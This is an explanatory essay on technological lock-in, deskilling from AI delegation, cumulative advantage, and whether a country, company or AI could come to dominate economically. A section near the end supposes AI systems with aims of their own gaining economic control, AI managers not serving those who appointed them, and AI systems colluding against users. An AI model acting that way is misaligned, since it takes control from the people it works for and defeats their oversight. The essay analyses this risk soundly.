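The best-known example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in the 1870s partly to stop the machine from jamming. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that this QWERTY layout won largely because schools and manuals happened to teach touch-typing on it first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. The Dvorak layout, introduced in the 1930s, never caught on, despite a claim, repeated by David, that typists would recover the cost of retraining within ten days.

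Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, reject that claim. They trace most of the evidence for the Dvorak layout to August Dvorak himself, who supervised the US Navy study that the layout's supporters often cite. They call that study rigged. According to Puffert, the ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis prefer put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2 to 6%, while the design expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%. Puffert accepts their conclusion that switching would not be worth the cost, but notes that they never answered David's account of how QWERTY came to win.

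Liebowitz and Margolis also divide lock-in into three degrees. In the first degree, an early choice persists but does no harm, like a habit of parting one's hair on the left. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time. The standard railway gauge, which George Stephenson copied from a mining tramway, may be an example. Many engineers would now prefer a wider gauge, but not enough to justify the cost of rebuilding the railways. In the third degree, people failed to get something better even though it was available and worth the expense. Only third-degree lock-in is a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis found no convincing case of it in private markets.

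Liebowitz and Margolis expect few such cases mainly because owners can pay people to switch. Suppose a company owns B in the example where B starts at 4 and A at 10. It would have to pay the first twenty adopters about 63 points in total to choose B. After that, B is the better choice without a subsidy, and the company can charge for the difference, which is nearly 24 points by the hundredth adopter. A's owner could also offer payments, but could afford less because A creates less value in the long run. They mention the Betamax video recorder, which had a two-year head start and still lost to VHS, whose tapes could record for longer.

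This remedy requires someone to know early which technology will turn out better. Puffert replies that in most of the disputed cases nobody did. Ownership can also prevent a switch. British railways kept small, outdated coal wagons until the mid-twentieth century, although one historian estimates that modern ones would have cut operating costs by about 56%. The collieries owned many of the wagons, the law entitled them to compensation, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons had been replaced. The change came only after the government nationalised both industries. This case may not count as third-degree lock-in, because nobody has worked out what it would have cost to change the rules earlier.

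Even when a market locks in to the best technology, one company can still take all the profits. The three degrees do not measure that, because they concern efficiency, which is not the main issue in who holds power. Liebowitz and Margolis also limit their optimism to markets. A population that would gain from removing a despot usually can't sign an enforceable contract to buy the despot out, so bad political arrangements may last a very long time.

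### Handing tasks to AI as a form of adoption

Arthur's model can illustrate how people might hand their work to AI, although nobody has shown that delegation follows it. In this example, option A is giving a job to an AI system and option B is giving it to a person. Managers with jobs to assign arrive one after another, and some prefer AI while others prefer people. Adopting AI has increasing returns because each job it is given helps its developers find and fix mistakes and gives firms a reason to build their software and procedures around it.

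A person who stops doing a job gets worse at it, whereas a steam car didn't get worse when a neighbour bought a petrol one. Suppose that each job by which AI leads also lowers the payoff from using a person by 0.1 points, and each job by which people lead raises it by 0.1. A manager who prefers people then chooses AI once it is 10 jobs ahead instead of 20, and the average time to lock-in falls from 400 jobs to 100. These numbers are invented, but any loss of skill from disuse would reduce the lead AI needs for lock-in.

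Delegation also differs from Arthur's model in two ways. AI systems improve for many reasons besides the number of jobs they do, so the walk drifts in their favour, as it does when 55% of adopters prefer A. Chance then has little effect on whether AI wins, and lock-in matters mainly because it makes the result hard to reverse. On the other hand, a manager can change their mind next month, whereas Arthur's adopters never can.

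The remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis describe also favours AI companies, which own their systems and can sell them cheaply at first to win customers. Nobody would profit similarly from paying to preserve the future skills of a whole profession, because nobody owns them. Hospitals, professional bodies and governments might still pay for reasons other than profit.

Two recent models make skill and delegation depend on each other. In *The enrichment paradox* (2026), people learn at a rate proportional to H·(1 − D), where H is their skill and D is the fraction of tasks they delegate. If H falls almost to zero, learning nearly stops even when people delegate nothing, so taking the AI away does not bring the skill back. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) assumes instead that unused skill drifts towards a default level, which may be well above zero. The loss is irreversible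 in the first model because it assumes that people with no skill can't learn. Real beginners learn from teachers, books and recordings, so the loss would be permanent only if those disappeared too.

Even permanent dependence on AI could leave the important decisions with people at the companies that supply it.

### Evidence that people lose skills

The most direct evidence of skill loss at work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight suspicious growths. The centres then used AI on some days but not others. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three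 months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The proportion of unassisted examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study compared two periods and had no control group of doctors who never used AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other things also changed. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see people on their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have hurried, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no record of how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Even the examinations with AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than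 the centres had achieved without it a few months earlier. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or something unrelated to AI had lowered detection in examinations both with and without it.

A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The measure was the proportion of examinations that found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

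| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may fade once people go back to working alone. But some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, and improvement from ordinary practice over those months could have hidden a small loss. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the medical evidence up to August 2026 and concluded that it doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

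*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a randomized experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Students with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 48% higher than the others in mathematics practice, but 17% lower in a later exam without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 191 of 354 people an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then asked everyone to solve the same further problems unaided. Those who had used AI did worse and gave up more readily.

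Other experiments have mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz. It also cites an opposite result from Contractor and Reyes, whose 211 participants did better on an unaided test after using AI and kept most of the gain a week later. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players finished a game with about 27 of 64 discs when AI helped them and 22 when it didn't, but the help gave them no reliable advantage in later rounds without it.

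How people use AI probably explains part of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes found that people who asked for explanations kept what they had gained, while those who had the AI write text for them lost it. Their participants chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked for more explanations. *Borrowed or kept?* avoids this problem by assigning each participant an approach. Twenty minutes after a writing session, people told to adopt the AI's output reasoned worse than people who had never used AI, while those who first had to commit to their own position did not.

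Most of these experiments lasted between minutes and weeks. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that they don't by themselves establish durable skill loss. Lock-in would require a loss that lasts for years across a whole profession.

### How people could take the work back

Recovery depends on whether people have lost a skill or never had it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls the first deskilling and the second never-skilling. The Norwegian results suggest that an experienced doctor who is out of practice might recover within weeks. If a hospital had not taught new doctors to work without AI for ten years, it would have to train them from the beginning and might have trouble finding anyone to teach them.

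Never-skilling is a particular risk because AI tends to take over routine work first, and beginners learn from routine work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving people some tasks that AI could do more efficiently, so that they stay in practice. For example, a hospital could switch its AI off one day a week. It would be slightly less efficient, but it could more easily stop relying on AI later.

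Even if people still have the skills to do the work, firms acting alone may be unable to return it to them from AI. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* (1995) explains that a user acting alone will stay with the established technology unless the gain from switching exceeds the cost. A bank that returned to human loan officers would have to hire them, rebuild its procedures and work more slowly than its rivals. Every bank might prefer that they all go back, but none would want to go first. A law requiring every bank to keep enough trained staff would solve this, because no bank would lose ground to the others by complying.

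This assumes that people still have the authority to take the work back. While they do, they can reverse delegation by paying for it, although the cost grows as firms build more around AI. If AI systems controlled the budgets and decisions needed to return to human work, people would have no enforceable way to buy back what they had given up, as in the situation Liebowitz and Margolis describe outside markets.

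## The Matthew effect and the forces that let others catch up

Feedback can lock a whole market into one option, but it can also benefit individual competitors. A scientist, company or country that has succeeded once often finds the next success easier. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have.

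### Success, luck and quality

Merton used the term "Matthew effect" more narrowly than people do now, to mean that well-known scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. He relied on interviews with Nobel laureates, who described two common situations. When a famous scientist and a beginner write a paper together, readers remember the famous name. When two scientists independently make the same discovery, the better-known one usually gets the recognition. One physics laureate first lost credit to famous colleagues and later received it for things other people had worked out.

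Credit compounds only because institutions give honoured scientists better facilities, which help them do more work that earns honours. Merton also saw a benefit for science as a whole. Any one chemist read only about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals, so a familiar name helped draw readers to important work.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price turned the idea into a mathematical model in 1976. Price, in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, starts with many identical urns, each containing one red ball and one black. Drawing a red ball counts as a success, and the player puts it back along with another red one. The player keeps drawing from the same urn until a black ball ends its run. After n successes the urn contains n + 1 red balls and one black, so

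chance of another success = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

The chance of success is 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one success and 10/11 after nine. Out of 1,000 urns, about 500 never have a success, about 100 have at least nine, and about ten have at least 99. Someone who saw only the final scores might think those ten urns started with unusually good odds, although all 1,000 started the same.

Failure does not lower anyone's later chances in this model, because Price regarded an uncited paper as a non-event. The model therefore leaves out the half of the verse in which the poor lose what they have. In a more general version, new papers keep appearing, and each existing citation is equally likely to attract the next one. A paper with ten times as many citations then gains new ones ten times as fast, which is the growth law with p = 1. Most papers end up with very few citations and a handful with an enormous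 number, so extreme inequality doesn't require p to be above 1.

Lasting differences in quality can produce similar patterns without any feedback. Suppose that half of all researchers have a 50% chance of winning any grant, the other half have a 10% chance, and winning changes nobody's chances. In the first round, 30% of researchers win, mostly from the stronger half. In the second round, 43% of the earlier winners win again, compared with 24% of the earlier losers. Someone who saw only these results could wrongly conclude that a first grant nearly doubles the chance of a second.

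A few very large totals don't prove that success leads to more success either. *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, 2016) points out that such totals can also arise when small differences in some hidden trait cause large differences in success. To separate feedback from quality, researchers need cases where the first success goes to people more or less at random.

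### Experiments on early success

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website where 14,341 participants could download songs they had never heard. Only some participants saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided these participants into separate groups, each with its own download counts, so every song started from zero in each group.

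Visible counts made the hits bigger and harder to predict. Both effects were larger when other people's choices had more influence. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. A later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed 12,207 participants a false ranking that inverted the songs' popularity. For most songs the false popularity gradually became real, but the very best songs recovered in the long run.

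Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues then tried giving early success to real people at random. The sociologist Kieran Healy describes their experiments on four websites in *success breeds success up to a point* (2014). On Kickstarter, where people raise money for projects, the researchers picked 200 projects that had no funding yet and donated to a random 100. Other donors then gave to 70% of the projects that had received a donation, compared with 39% of the rest. Projects in the first group received an average of 2.49 later donations, compared with 1.11 for the rest.

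On Epinions, a review site, the researchers gave a "very helpful" rating to a random subset of 305 new reviews that they considered very helpful. Two weeks later the chosen reviews had an average of 14.9 further positive ratings, compared with 11.4 for the others. On Wikipedia they gave an award to a random subset of 521 highly productive editors, and the chosen editors went on to receive more awards from fellow editors than the rest did. On Change.org they added a dozen signatures to 100 of 200 new petitions. Those petitions attracted an average of 2.32 further signatures, compared with 1.74 for the others, a difference that could easily have been chance.

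In 2016 van de Rijt and other colleagues repeated the petition experiment with 400 petitions of their own, all about economic inequality in American states. Each petition started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from volunteers who supported it. This time the feedback was clear but tiny, with about 150 initial signatures producing one extra signature. They concluded that this kind of feedback was too weak to make much difference to whether a petition succeeds.

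Grants are a more consequential example. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studies a Dutch programme that gives about €250,000 each to researchers who recently finished their doctorates. Reviewers score the applications, and everyone above a cut-off gets the money. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off have nearly identical scores, so chance largely determines who wins. Comparing these two groups therefore measures the effect of winning without a randomised experiment.

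| Later outcome | Just below the cut-off | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Not counting the first grant, the narrow winners had received about €40,000 more than the narrow losers after four years and about €180,000 more after eight, by which time they had received more than twice as much. Bol and colleagues found no sign that the first grant had led the winners to publish more or attract more citations, so better research records don't seem to explain the gap. The earlier award may have impressed reviewers, or the money may have given the winners time to write better proposals.

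Some of the gap arose because narrow losers stopped applying. If they had applied as often as the narrow winners, with no change in their success rate per application, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10%, closing roughly a third of the gap. However, the extra applicants might have had weaker proposals than those who did apply. A country or company that falls behind in AI could also lose ground by giving up, even if it still had a reasonable chance of catching up.

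### What the experiments imply about the growth exponent

These studies show that success can cause more success. For a lead to run away, the benefit of a head start must also grow more than in proportion to its size, and in the two experiments that varied the size, it grew less than in proportion. In part of the Kickstarter experiment, projects received either no donation, 1% of their goal from one donor, or 4% from four donors. Further donors then gave to 32%, 74% and 87% of these projects, respectively. The first donor made a large difference, but the difference between one donor and four was not statistically significant.

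The growth law gives a rough value for p. If a head start r times as large brings R times as much later success, then p = ln(R)/ln(r). A percentage can't rise above 100, so the Kickstarter figures first need converting into average numbers of donations. If donations arrive independently, projects average about 1.35 donations when 74% of them get at least one, and about 2.04 when 87% do.

| Experiment | Head start | Later support | Rough p |
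|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | 1 donor, then 4 | 1.35 donations, then 2.04 | 0.3 |
| Change.org (2016) | 5 signatures, then 59 | 0.47 signatures, then 0.81 | 0.2 |

The petition figures exclude people who signed more than one of the 400 petitions. Including these people makes the exponent p almost zero, and with p this low, shares gradually become more equal. We can't estimate p from the Dutch grants because they compare one grant with none, and a gap that grows from €40,000 to €180,000 is compatible with any p above zero.

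These estimates probably understate the feedback in larger contests. None of the petitions had enough initial signatures to reach the site's list of popular petitions, which would have brought them many more readers. The experiments also tested only the effect of visible popularity, whereas a leading AI company might gain money, data and skilled staff at once. The results give reason to doubt that reputation alone leads to dominance, but they are weak evidence about the exponent when output is used to build more productive capacity.

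### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers a case where feedback would be much stronger. If AI could do both mental and physical work, it would restore the old loop between output and labour. Davidson expects p to be above 1 in that case, though most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much. The leading country in AI might then come to produce almost everything without attacking anyone. Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent this.

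If one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow by 3% a year, the larger is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, the smaller one stays 14 years behind, but output grows by a larger and larger factor in 14 years. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large and produces over 99% of their combined output.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output, more than any other country, but the other countries could trade with one another and grow faster as a single, larger bloc. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5%.

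Davidson thinks one country could become dominant by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would grow from 25% to 73%. The same increase would take China's share from a fifth to two thirds. The comparison is loose, because Britain's rise took four centuries and began from a very small base.

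A bare majority might also take too long to turn into dominance. If two blocs follow the growth law with p = 2, one that starts with 51% must grow almost 200-fold to reach 90%, whereas one that starts with 60% must grow only 16-fold. A narrow leader is therefore more likely to reach some limit on its growth while its rival is still a serious competitor.

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips require specialised materials and machines from many countries, including lithography equipment from the Dutch company ASML. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson supposes that an abrupt break might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that produced more than half of world output would still do so, and in a fast-growing economy it might recover within weeks. It could also separate gradually,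 or use the threat of separation to negotiate better terms.

This reasoning depends on everyone losing the same share of output. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two thirds of its production while the other countries lost half of theirs, both sides would then produce the same amount, and the leader would have given up its majority. Which side would lose more depends on who makes the parts that are hardest to replace, and we can't tell that from total output.

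A successful bloc might also fall apart. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control 1% of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, nothing stops 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. People who expected this might refuse to join. But Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc of countries together, and that a single country's government can stop its regions from breaking away. AI might also help members make promises they couldn't break.

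### How quickly technology spreads

Davidson's biggest doubt is about catch-up growth, the rapid growth of an economy that copies technology other people have already developed. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly because they did not have to invent everything themselves. But catching up isn't automatic, and in the figures Davidson presents, India's income per person in 2022 was still only about a seventh of the American level.

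AI developers also copy each other. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on training techniques from American companies. OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 easier to reproduce just by announcing it, with a graph showing that it performed better when given more time to reason. Developers can also pay to use a competitor's model and train their own on its answers, or buy a competitor's robot and take it apart to see how it works.

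Commercial incentives help other countries catch up. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States, so an American company with advanced AI could make a lot of money by helping, say, German manufacturers build better robots in their existing factories. If several AI companies competed for the business, the Germans might keep most of the gains. The robots would be in Germany and could build the next generation there. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban profitable sales and accept lower output now in return for a larger share later. Davidson thinks it would probably do so only if a small group had seized power, or if a bloc of allies wanted to hold back authoritarian rivals, as export controls on AI chips already do to some extent.

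The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that copying would be too slow once AI systems did most of the research. If they made the leader's progress a hundred times faster, human engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to reverse-engineer a new product, which would be obsolete by then. Leaks and spying would also decline, because no human employees would know the important secrets. Davidson answered that followers could also use AI to copy, and that copying should be easier than inventing because a finished product provides clues. Kokotajlo accepted this for followers with similarly capable AI, but expected them to get such AI too late.

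The disagreement is mostly about how a delay in time turns into a difference in level. If the follower stays L months behind and the leader's level doubles every D months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

With a six-month delay, the leader's level is about 1.2 times the follower's if it doubles every two years, 2 times if it doubles every six months, and 64 times if it doubles every month. Davidson accepted that a six-month lead during extremely fast progress might be too large for other countries to overcome by reverse engineering. But rapid progress in AI software could slow down years before the building of factories and robots was finished, giving followers time to obtain equally good AI. Kokotajlo expected the rapid software progress to overlap with this construction.

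Existing companies could also slow the leader down. If ASML had knowledge that the leading AI developer needed, it could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and make a deal with a rival. Kokotajlo thought a developer with vastly superior AI could get around this by buying ASML, stealing its data or hiring its suppliers. Davidson doubted that theft would work, because some of the knowledge is on computers with no internet connection or only in people's heads.

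### Could one company do it?

A company would find it easier than a country to refuse sales that helped its rivals. Davidson imagines a company that automates AI research first and then buys most of the world's AI chips, perhaps because its demonstrations attract more investment than anyone else's. It would control nearly all the world's AI labour but would still need machines and factories.

The world has roughly $400 trillion of productive physical capital, if it produces $100 trillion a year and has four times that in capital. A company that spent $1 trillion a year would never buy up half of it. It would have to build equipment that could make more equipment. If it started with $1 trillion of such equipment and had nine months before a rival caught up, it would need nine doublings, or one a month:

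$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

If each doubling took two months, the company would have only about $23 trillion after nine months. If each took a year, as Davidson estimated for the period just after AGI arrived, it would have $1.7 trillion. Davidson therefore thought the company would probably fail. In a later edit, Davidson argued that the calculation should start after AI had rapidly improved its own software, when more capable AI might build robots that doubled faster. Davidson therefore came to see success as more plausible.

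The company would also have to keep the government from intervening while it became a major industrial power. Even if it succeeded, its owners would become dominant rather than its AI systems, unless the owners had lost control of them.

### How far behind the followers are

Some AI developers now trail others by close to nine months. Much of the evidence concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most of the best closed models are available only through their developers' own services. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI originally estimated that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best closed ones on average. It puts the lag at four months for the period since January 2026.

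Other tests suggest a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* covers a test of cyber capabilities and a test of how well models understand photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The best score on the furniture test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open-weight models about seven months behind. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports cyber results from the British government's AI Security Institute. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private.

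| Test | Estimated lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber capabilities, AI Security Institute, August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber capabilities, Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Public benchmarks may make the followers look better than they are, because developers can prepare their models for questions they have already seen. The lags also cover only models that outsiders can test, so a developer with a stronger unreleased model would be further ahead than the table shows.

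GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber test, comes from the Chinese developer Z.ai, so Chinese developers were at most about seven months behind the best released models on that test. The longer-term trend is less clear. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. That is what one would expect if followers occasionally catch up by copying a new technique and then fall behind again when the leaders find the next one.

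A roughly constant lag means followers are improving about as fast as the leaders, not that they are about to overtake them. It also shows that the leaders have not pulled away despite their much higher revenue. But if AI progress accelerates, the same lag will mean a larger gap in capability. Followers who depend on using the leaders' models or reading their announcements might also fall further behind if the leaders became more secretive.

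Computing power is harder to copy than a training method. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site in Horinger, one of the largest AI data centres in China, had only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. This compares two sites rather than two countries, but it shows why a developer whose models are only slightly behind can be much less powerful. Even if its models were equally good, a rival with fourteen times the computing capacity could run about fourteen times as many copies.

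### When the leader is AI and the follower is humanity

In all these contests, the leaders and followers are countries or companies. If AI systems themselves pulled ahead, humanity would be the follower, and some of the usual ways of catching up would no longer work. A poor country can train its people in methods that are common elsewhere, and they may eventually work as well as anyone. But training can't make people think a hundred times faster or let them duplicate an experienced colleague overnight. Low wages, which have helped many poor countries attract industry, would also be much less of an advantage against cheap AI labour.

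People could still copy what AI systems discovered. If an AI system designed a better battery, a human-run factory could make it, so the human level would rise. But the human share could still fall, because AI systems might have designed several more generations of batteries by the time the factory was ready. Kokotajlo's argument applies more strongly to humanity than to a rival country, since unaided people really would copy at human speed.

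In practice, people would use AI to compete. If a shipping firm can't plan routes as quickly as an AI-run rival, it can have AI plan them. Open-weight models make this easier, because nobody needs a leading developer's permission to run them. But humans are catching up only if the AI does what the firm wants. Suppose that AI systems with aims of their own control 10% of an economy, and that people try to keep up by handing another 60% to AI managers. Humans still control 90% if those managers serve the people who appointed them, but AI systems control 70% if the managers don't and nobody can replace them.

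People might find it hard to tell which situation they were in. A manager who can't follow an AI system's reasoning can check its results, but the effects of some bad decisions take years to appear. Using AI systems from several developers to check each other would help if the systems did not share the same faults or work together against their users. AI systems might have trouble staying united for the same reason as Davidson's bloc of 51 people, though a split among them would not necessarily return power to humans.

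The spread of technology can therefore make it less likely that one country dominates others, but more likely that AI systems dominate people. When American companies sell AI services to German factories, it is harder for the United States to outgrow Germany, but AI systems also make more of the decisions in both countries. Export controls could have the opposite effects. The fourth premise of the argument for AI dominance, that humans without comparable AI can't keep up, is probably true in a fast-growing economy. But most people competing in such an economy would have AI of their own, so the fifth premise, about whether people or AI systems control what that AI gains, matters more.

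## Reinvesting income in more AI

Higher output pays for more machines, as when a profitable data centre finances a second one, but in rich countries it no longer leads to more people. As long as machines need people to run them, the shortage of people limits what extra machines can achieve. If AI and robots could do the work themselves, an economy could spend its income on more of everything that production requires.

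In the talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek describes AI as the latest change in what limits production. For most of history, land was scarce and labour was plentiful. The Industrial Revolution made labour the scarce input. AI may turn labour into something that factories can make.

### A simple capital model

Capital means everything productive besides labour, such as machines, buildings and chips. Suppose that an economy saves a fraction s of its output Y each year and spends it on new capital, while a fraction δ of its existing capital K wears out:

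dK/dt = s·Y − δ·K

Let s be 20% and δ be 5%, and let there always be 100 workers. In one version of the economy, machines need workers, and output is Y = √(100·K), so four times as much capital only doubles output. In the other version, a unit of capital can do everything a worker can, and each of them produces half a unit of output a year, so Y = 0.5·(K + 100). If firms pay workers what an extra worker would add to output, the two economies develop as follows:

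| Capital | Growth of capital, machines need workers | Workers' share of income | Growth of capital, machines replace workers | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 50% | 15% | 50% |
| 400 | 5% | 50% | 7.5% | 20% |
| 1,600 | 0% | 50% | 5.6% | 6% |

When machines need workers, increasing capital from 100 units to 400 doubles savings but quadruples the cost of replacing worn-out machines. At 1,600 units, replacement uses up all the savings and growth stops. By then, each worker's wage has risen fourfold.

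When machines can replace workers, each unit of capital pays for 0.1 units of new capital a year and loses only 0.05, so growth never falls below 5%. Wages stay where they started while total income keeps rising. Growth continues without end if

s·A > δ

where A is what a unit of capital produces without any help from labour. In terms of the growth law, this is the exponential case, p = 1. The loop from income to machines does not speed up by itself, but anything that raises A, such as better AI, raises the growth rate for good.

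The two versions differ in their elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the first and infinite in the second. An elasticity of 2 means that if wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment, firms use 20% more equipment per worker. Accumulating capital raises the share of income that goes to its owners if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1.

In practice, automation takes over some tasks before others. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models work as tasks that differ in complexity, with machines able to do increasingly complex ones over time. Automation pushes wages down, while capital accumulation pushes them up. If enough very complex tasks always remain, people never run out of work and wages may rise forever.

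### Piketty's theory, past and future

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. He argued that only strong redistribution or a shock such as a major war interrupts this. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that Piketty was probably wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

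They compare the rich of the past to a few families who own all the oases in a desert. One owner who digs another well earns more, but if every owner keeps digging until water is plentiful, its price falls so far that they earn less in total than before, and everyone else gets cheap water. Similarly, when the rich all accumulated machines, each machine earned less and the workers who ran them earned more.

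Several kinds of evidence support this account. Capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed between 20% and 40%, even though capital itself has grown enormously. Among the most technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. Trammell and Patel also cite a review by Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, taken from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. The review found very robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour.

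The count of 2,419 estimates overstates the independent evidence, since each study supplied about 31 on average and many concern the same economy. All the estimates come from periods when machines could not do most jobs, so they are evidence against Piketty's account of the past but don't show what the elasticity would be once AI can do those jobs. Less reassuringly, capital's share of income in American nonfarm business has risen to as much as 44%, by one recent figure.

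Trammell and Patel predict what would follow from full automation, which they define as a state where capital is abundant and machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, and their wages might even be high, but production would no longer require their labor. Owners of capital would then be selling something that stays valuable however much of it there is.

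Income would start to be distributed like capital ownership, which is much less equal than income is now. The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. For publicly traded shares it is probably above 0.9. The richest 1% of households own 54% of these shares, and the poorer half own 1%. Many poorer households own a home and little else, and an ordinary house doesn't help build robots or chips.

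If everybody then saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, inequality would stay at its new, very high level. Trammell and Patel expect neither condition to hold. Suppose two families have equal fortunes and both earn 10% a year, but one reinvests 90% of the income and the other reinvests half. After fifty years, the first family is about 6.5 times as rich as the second. Before full automation, a rush to save would have helped the second family by lowering returns and raising wages, but afterward nothing in the market corrects the gap.

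The rich probably also earn higher returns than the poor. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now, and the investors who can buy into them while they are growing fastest are mostly large. AI could narrow the gap in returns by making it cheaper to pool small savings, but Trammell and Patel think the poor are unlikely ever to earn higher returns than the rich.

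Families also lose fortunes, which can keep inequality from growing forever. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) models an economy in which each household has a small chance every year of losing or spending everything it owns. The distribution of wealth then stabilizes, and its inequality depends on α, capital's share of income after depreciation. In the simplest version of the model, the richest 1% hold a fraction 0.01^(1−α) of all wealth, including the value of future wages. This is 4% if α is 0.3 and 63% if α is 0.9.

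The simple version of the model understates present inequality, so the fuller version adds risky investments to match it. In the fuller version, the automation of routine jobs since 1980 accounts for about three quarters of the measured rise in inequality among the highest incomes. More automation therefore concentrates wealth even when some fortunes are lost along the way. Trammell and Patel add that AI might make such losses rarer, for instance by helping people set up trusts that stop their heirs from spending the money.

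### Whether workers' share must fall to zero

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share will approach 100%. Albrecht points out that this would require capital to keep earning enough to justify buying more of it, however much already exists. If returns fall too low, perhaps because land or energy runs short, accumulation stops. Capital might then receive 70% or 80% of income, with the rest going to workers.

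Albrecht's main concern is depreciation, because the progress that lets AI replace workers also makes last year's AI obsolete. If equipment loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return for waiting, capital has to earn at least 33% a year forever. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that graphics chips lose 30% of their value each year.

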